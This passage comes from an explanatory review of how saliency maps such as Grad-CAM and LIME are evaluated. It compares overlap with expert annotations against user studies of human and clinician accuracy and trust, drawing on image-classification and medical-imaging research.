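In the ultrasound study, the control may not match the ventricle closely enough. Blood looks dark on ultrasound, and the replacement pixels come from outside the ventricle and exclude the darkest values. Filling the ventricle therefore changes its brightness as well as its structure, while filling other tissue may change brightness much less. Han and Kim write that their test would not detect a network that relies only on the position of the dark area. But the procedure seems to remove that area too, so the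 output of such a network might well change.

Finally, the network may use a region even if replacing it leaves the prediction unchanged. Han and Kim point out that a network could get equivalent information from the heart muscle around the ventricle. If either source is enough, replacing only one will leave the estimate almost unchanged, just as replacing two frames did when 30 others remained. This could explain some of the 62 per cent of cases in which neither region seemed to matter. Replacing the ventricle and the highlighted region together, with a control of the same total area, would help identify these cases.

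## Whether higher overlap makes an explanation more useful

A radiologist who looks at a heatmap usually has to decide whether to accept the network's diagnosis. Overlap with expert annotations measures how useful a map is for this decision only if people decide better with high-overlap maps than with low-overlap ones. The few experiments that have tested this found weak or inconsistent links between overlap and the quality of people's decisions.

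### Judging a network's labels

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people a photograph with a network's most likely label and its confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was right. Of the 320 lay participants who passed attention checks, about half judged ImageNet photographs and the rest judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and misclassified another third, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to fool it.

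Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence high. Three other groups had no attribution map. They saw the label and confidence alone, a heatmap of the most conspicuous object from a program that ignores the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label. The table gives the mean percentage of right answers:

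| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, neither attribution method differed significantly from the heatmap that ignored the classifier. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with no heatmap. In a follow-up, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with similar photographs (76.7 per cent) than with Grad-CAM (68.0 per cent).

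The averages don't show how people's acceptance of labels changed. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, people with Grad-CAM accepted 89.1 per cent of the correct labels, compared with 85.6 per cent for people who saw only the confidence. But they rejected slightly fewer of the wrong labels, 59.4 against 60.8 per cent. Accepting more labels raises accuracy when the network is usually right. For ImageNet's normal mix of photographs, Nguyen and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 84.8 per cent with the confidence alone and up to 88.8 per cent with a heatmap. Automatically accepting every label above a set confidence would reach 80.8 per cent.

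### The correlation with overlap

To relate these answers to overlap, the researchers took the 150 unaltered photographs in each dataset that the network classified correctly. They scored each map against the annotated box using the pointing game with a tolerance of 15 pixels, IoU, and the box-based localisation test commonly used on object photographs, with a match threshold of 0.5.

To binarise the maps, they tried 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and chose 0.05, which gave both attribution methods their best box-based score on 150 correctly classified photographs. At such a low threshold, the highlighted region can include areas that look almost blank in the heatmap. The participants saw graded colours, and a higher threshold might better match the parts they noticed.

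For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for box-based localisation. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. At the highest correlation, 0.22, IoU accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy between photographs. People often accepted a correct label even when the map barely overlapped the object, presumably because they could recognise the object themselves.

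The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because only about two people judged each photograph with a given map. A photograph's measured accuracy was therefore usually 0, 50 or 100 per cent. If true accuracy varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around a mean of 89, a true correlation of 0.36 would be measured as about 0.22. The same noise would not reduce a strong correlation to near zero.

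A more serious limit is that the network was right about all the photographs in this analysis, so participants were accurate whenever they accepted the label. The correlation therefore shows only whether people accept correct labels more often when the map fits the object, not whether a well-placed map helps them notice mistakes. A map that covers a dog might be just as persuasive when the network has the breed wrong.

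The results also cover only two attribution methods, and each correlation is across photographs within one method. Testing whether methods with a higher mean IoU help people more would require many methods.

### A graded mask from ten annotators

A box gives equal weight to a dog's face and its back, which could be one reason for the weak correlations. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, built masks that distinguish them. For each of 1,100 photographs and 400 texts, ten crowd workers selected the areas or words that best represented the object or topic. A pixel's value in the mask rose with the number of workers who selected it. The researchers then removed anything outside the object's exact outline.

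They compared the mask with the attribution map without a threshold. If $a_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $h_i$ is the mask's value and $N$ is the number of pixels, the score is 1 minus the mean absolute error:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|a_i-h_i|$$

Suppose the mask has the values 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0 in five cells, and the map has 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The absolute differences add up to 0.6, so the score is 1 − 0.6/5, or 0.88. Against a plain outline of the first three cells, the same map would score 0.72, because the outline gives all three cells a value of 1.

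Removing the threshold doesn't remove the effect of the object's size. A blank map scores 0.64 against this graded mask, and 0.82 if the image has five more cells of background. However, Mohseni and colleagues write that a map with no overlap has an error of 1, and they report scores below 0.3. Neither is likely if they averaged over every pixel of a photograph with plenty of background. Perhaps they divided by something smaller than $N$. Dividing by $\sum_i \max(a_i,h_i)$, for example, would turn the score into a graded version of IoU:

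$$\frac{\sum_i \min(a_i,h_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i,h_i)}$$

The map in the example would then score 0.73 and the blank map 0.

To test the masks, the researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and asked 200 other crowd workers to rate from 1 to 10 how well each map explained the animal. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the score against the graded mask and at 0.27 with the score against the outline. The stronger correlation has the larger p-value (0.002, compared with less than 0.001 for the weaker one), which is impossible if both come from the same number of photographs, so the two may not be directly comparable.

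The graded mask probably did better because annotators tended to select faces and raters liked maps that highlighted faces. But the result partly reflects agreement between two groups of crowd workers about what represents a cat, and the raters didn't have to use the map to decide anything.

Their ratings were also biased. They rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the measured errors did not explain the difference. They were also more critical of maps that missed part of the animal than of maps that highlighted the background. A map that correctly showed the network using only a cat's ear could therefore get worse ratings than one that covered the whole cat and some of the sofa.

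### Satisfaction, ability and mathematical scores

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested what people could do with saliency maps and asked what they thought of them. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology. Each saw maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps mostly trace edges. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photographs of one ImageNet class and the maps for those photographs. They then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

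| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical metrics on which it was best, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Mass share in the annotated boxes | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Participants' satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. Participants estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, while Guided Backpropagation did best on the mathematical metrics. Which method a researcher prefers, if any, could therefore depend on the kind of measure.

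The study did not use IoU, and mass share was the only overlap score among its seven metrics. Although people did best with Grad-CAM, it scored lowest on mass share. For Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, though, people's estimates within each method were better for classes with more attribution inside the boxes. The average error was smaller for a class with a mass share of 0.5 than for one with 0.3, by about 2.8 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 3.6 points with Guided Backpropagation. For LIME, there was no significant link between mass share and error.

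This is the most favourable result for overlap in the study, but it comes from just 12 classes. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes, so it probably overstates how certain the link is. Large objects could also explain the link, because they raise the mass share and may make the classifier's accuracy easier to guess. Kares and colleagues note that an earlier study by Colin and others found no link between the same score and people's performance.

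The way the researchers displayed the maps may also have helped Grad-CAM. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas LIME's background was faint and Guided Backpropagation had no background. Because every participant saw maps, the experiment can't show whether any method was better than no map.

### Trust and accuracy among clinicians

Clinicians care which regions a heatmap highlights. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), neurosurgeons expected heatmaps to pick out the features inside a brain tumour that determine its grade. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. In one of them, radiologists trusted a system less because its maps located prostate lesions poorly.

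The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues compares overlap with trust case by case, although it measures overlap between named features rather than regions. When the clinician and the system made the same diagnosis, the rank correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.09. It was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for harmless moles. Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more. Clinicians' trust in the system averaged 7.6 out of 10 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't.

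Adding explanations to the system's diagnoses also raised trust by 17.5 per cent, but it did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, rose from 72.3 to 73.2 per cent.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, did find a significant gain in balanced accuracy, from 79.9 per cent without explanations to 82.7 per cent with them. However, the dermatologists had already diagnosed the same images without explanations, so seeing them a second time may have contributed to the gain. The lung-scan study by Nady and colleagues, with its mean IoU of 0.72, has the same weakness. Its three radiologists read the scans first without Grad-CAM and then with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per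 cent. Both studies compare explanations with no explanations, so neither shows that better-placed maps helped more.

A correct explanation can even do harm. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with AI advice, accompanied by a written explanation, a heatmap, both or neither. Correct explanations helped when the advice was correct, but misled people into agreeing with it when it was wrong. For example, if a network misclassifies a harmless shadow as pneumonia, a heatmap that highlights exactly the area a radiologist would inspect can make the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

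Accepting more of an AI's predictions can still improve results when the AI is usually right. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists who saw heatmaps followed 82.1 per cent of the AI's accurate predictions, while those without heatmaps followed 72.4 per cent. The group with heatmaps also performed better overall. The gain might disappear at a hospital where the AI made more mistakes.

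### When finding the object is the task

Overlap should predict usefulness best when a person needs the map to find something. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) supports this. It proposes a correction that makes maps fit object outlines better and reports a test of the corrected maps on 200 people. Participants had to name the class the model was focusing on, for instance in a photograph with both a horse and a dog. With the correction, they answered more accurately, felt more confident and trusted the explanation more. This task is almost the same as the overlap test, since a map that covers only the dog reveals the answer.

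In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons found attribution maps the least effective of several kinds of explanation. One complaint was that the maps concentrated on clearly visible anatomy rather than the transitional areas where surgery is most dangerous. A map could match the outline of an organ almost perfectly and still give an experienced surgeon no new information. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, therefore assesses relevance to the clinical task separately from agreement with the annotations.

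### Why overlap is still worth measuring

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat. Mohseni and colleagues point out that participants can't unlearn what they have seen, so each new version of a method needs new participants. Experts only have to draw the masks once, and anyone can then use them to score many methods under the same conditions. A developer who changes one setting can find out within minutes whether the maps have moved away from the lesions.

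User studies are also less reliable than they may seem. Ud Din and colleagues found that 33 of the 51 studies they reviewed had ten or fewer clinicians, and they rated 31 of the 51 as having a high risk of bias. A study with so few clinicians would easily miss a gain of two or three percentage points.

Overlap also has the advantage that a pleasant colour scheme or a confident tone can't raise it, whereas ratings and trust can reward explanations for being persuasive. Mohseni and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations increased the trust of experts in law and criminal justice. In one study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

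Even if the overlap score remains valid, training a network until its maps match what doctors expect, as Chanda and colleagues did for melanoma, may make its wrong diagnoses more convincing to doctors, as well as its correct ones. Researchers could test for this by showing doctors some cases in which the network is wrong and counting how often they notice.
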